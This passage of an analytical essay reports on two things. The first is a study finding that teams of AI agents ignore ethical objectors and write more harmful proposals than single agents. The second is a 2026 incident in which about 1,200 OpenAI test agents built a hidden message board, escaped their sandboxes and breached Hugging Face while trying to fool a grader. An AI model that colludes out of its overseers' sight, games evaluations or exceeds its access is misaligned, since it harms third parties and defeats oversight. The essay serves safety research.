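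That does not cover managers who know what their software will do. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggests that this is already a practical question. They inferred from pricing patterns which stations had begun to use pricing software. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. If a station's owner bought the software because it would discourage price cuts, then the owner intended the high prices, even though no two people ever discussed them.

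### Teams that work around their objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of AI agents with a common task can behave worse than one agent working alone. Competition can't explain this, because the agents share a task. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used the company's Claude models.

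The researchers gave the agents twelve tasks in which doing well for the business could mean harming people. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide had pursued the same goals by discriminating against some borrowers.

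In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A single agent and an organization of agents running on the same model did each task separately. The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. In the software team, a project manager divided up the work, and the programmers approved each other's code. Another AI model graded the consultants' proposals for business value and for ethics, which Shen and colleagues define as how well a proposal followed principles adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

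With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations' proposals scored higher than single agents' for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. In a task about expanding a social media business, for instance, single agents averaged 6.53 and organizations 3.41.

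An AI grader might prefer cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The raters didn't know which proposals came from organizations. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from organizations 0.38, a slightly smaller gap than the AI grader's 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics, and they agreed only moderately with the AI grader about individual proposals.

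Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and traced the gap to two causes. One was that constraints got lost when a manager divided up the work. An agent that had to produce financial projections or search the web seldom considered whether the whole plan might hurt anyone, because nobody had made that part of its job. A single agent worked on the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while organizations almost always left the safeguards out.

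The other cause was that objections had little effect. When agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run with the software team, however, a programmer proposed an approach that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced version, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

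How often a group of agents carries out a harmful job can depend heavily on whether one refusal stops it, even if each agent is just as likely to refuse. Suppose that ten agents each refuse half the time, independently of each other. If a single refusal stops the job, it goes ahead in only 1 of 1,024 attempts on average. If the others can carry on without those who refuse, it goes ahead in 1,023 of 1,024, because it stops only when all ten refuse. Agents that run on the same model would tend to refuse together, so the difference would be smaller.

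The agents in these tasks worked towards the profit their client wanted, without the concern for other people that a single agent would have shown. No agent needed to intend harm for this to happen, and the organization's structure explains the loss of concern better than any member's intentions do. But the researchers designed the tasks to make profit and ethics conflict, so the results can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

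Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various lines of communication, and the gap did not depend much on the arrangement. Simply adding reviewers didn't close it either.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between the single agent and the organization shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.142 because both improved by about 0.21. Better training of individual models can therefore carry over to a team, but it narrowed the gap in only two of the three settings.

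The results for OpenAI's models were less clear. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organization. Organizations of GPT-5-mini agents were less effective than single agents, partly because they often formatted emails incorrectly. When the researchers graded the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules, they found a gap in some scenarios, including the bank's, but not in others. The study used models from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for the models companies use now.

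Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees but cautions that none of the studies he reviews establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. In a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged only 5.16 out of 7 for ethics. The organizations may therefore have made existing faults worse instead of creating new ones.

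Another experiment that Großmann describes comes closer to a result that no member favours. Each agent had a default opinion but also tended to conform to the others, and conformity could push the whole population to the opposite opinion. In that case, there is no point in looking for an agent that wanted the result.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no assigned roles and no common task. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

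Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the discussion began. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task as intended. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store and that it could leave messages there, so it left a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

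About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that users had left exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to go further. According to OpenAI, they gained access to a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents did not need the attack to achieve their own goal. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task, and METR believes that they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that a grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

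METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Both could be true of different agents or different days, since early messages on the board included requests for material about the tasks. But METR's explanation seems better for the attack itself. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them.

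METR's evidence has limits too. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model, and most of the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR found no sign that its AI assistants had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

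### Did "the swarm" want anything?

"The swarm wanted to break into Hugging Face" could mean that the agents all had the same aim because they were near-copies of each other. This reading is quite plausible, since nearly all of them ran on one model, and they had similar tasks and training. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack soon joined in.

OpenAI also found likely causes of the agents' behaviour in their training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and thinks the models carried this habit over to channels they improvised. In one of the research model's training runs, serious cases of unauthorized communication became much more common as training went on.

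But training and instructions had given each agent the aim of passing its own test, just as each fish farmer wants money for himself. Breaking into Hugging Face was only a means to passing the test. The agents cooperated because a general way of fooling the grader would have helped all of them. Unlike the firms in Critch's production web, they had no reason to compete, so an agent usually lost little by helping another.

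The sentence could also mean that the agents had a joint plan, and some of the evidence supports that reading too. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. In a sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received assignments from the newcomer, directly or through others. The agents developed rules for deciding who could change a shared file and for asking others to wait or stop.

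To help the group, some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own task if anything went wrong. Others tried to recruit agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the secret text and so expected the grader to disqualify them. Those volunteers had little to lose, which partly explains why they helped. METR also found a general inclination to help "peers" in the agents' reasoning.

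The agents had many smaller plans but no procedure for adopting one as a group. The agent that had directed many others was not a main coordinator of the attack, and it seemed to lose interest when it found no connection between Hugging Face and its own task. One agent announced a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. Another came up with a way for agents to report on the grader after submitting their work, then removed its own reporting device because the device might spoil its result. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious.

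So neither meaning is quite right. The agents had similar aims, and groups of them made joint plans, but nothing shows that the collective had an aim of its own. Many agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. In a passage Großmann quotes from METR's report, one of them noted that the attack was outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

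The collective's response to disruptions suggests the same thing. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents built another within about two days. Removing the messages evidently did little, because the agents still had the same training and impossible tasks. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The collective may have depended on its coordinators, but the attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

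Shutting down the coordinators might break up a joint plan, but if training has given thousands of agents the same habits, other agents can take the coordinators' place. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have kept most of the agents off the board. OpenAI reports that in a similar test, the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT can make them over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

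No one at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accurately describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but that description leaves out the company's own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

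According to the technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, other staff discovered that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using one in May.
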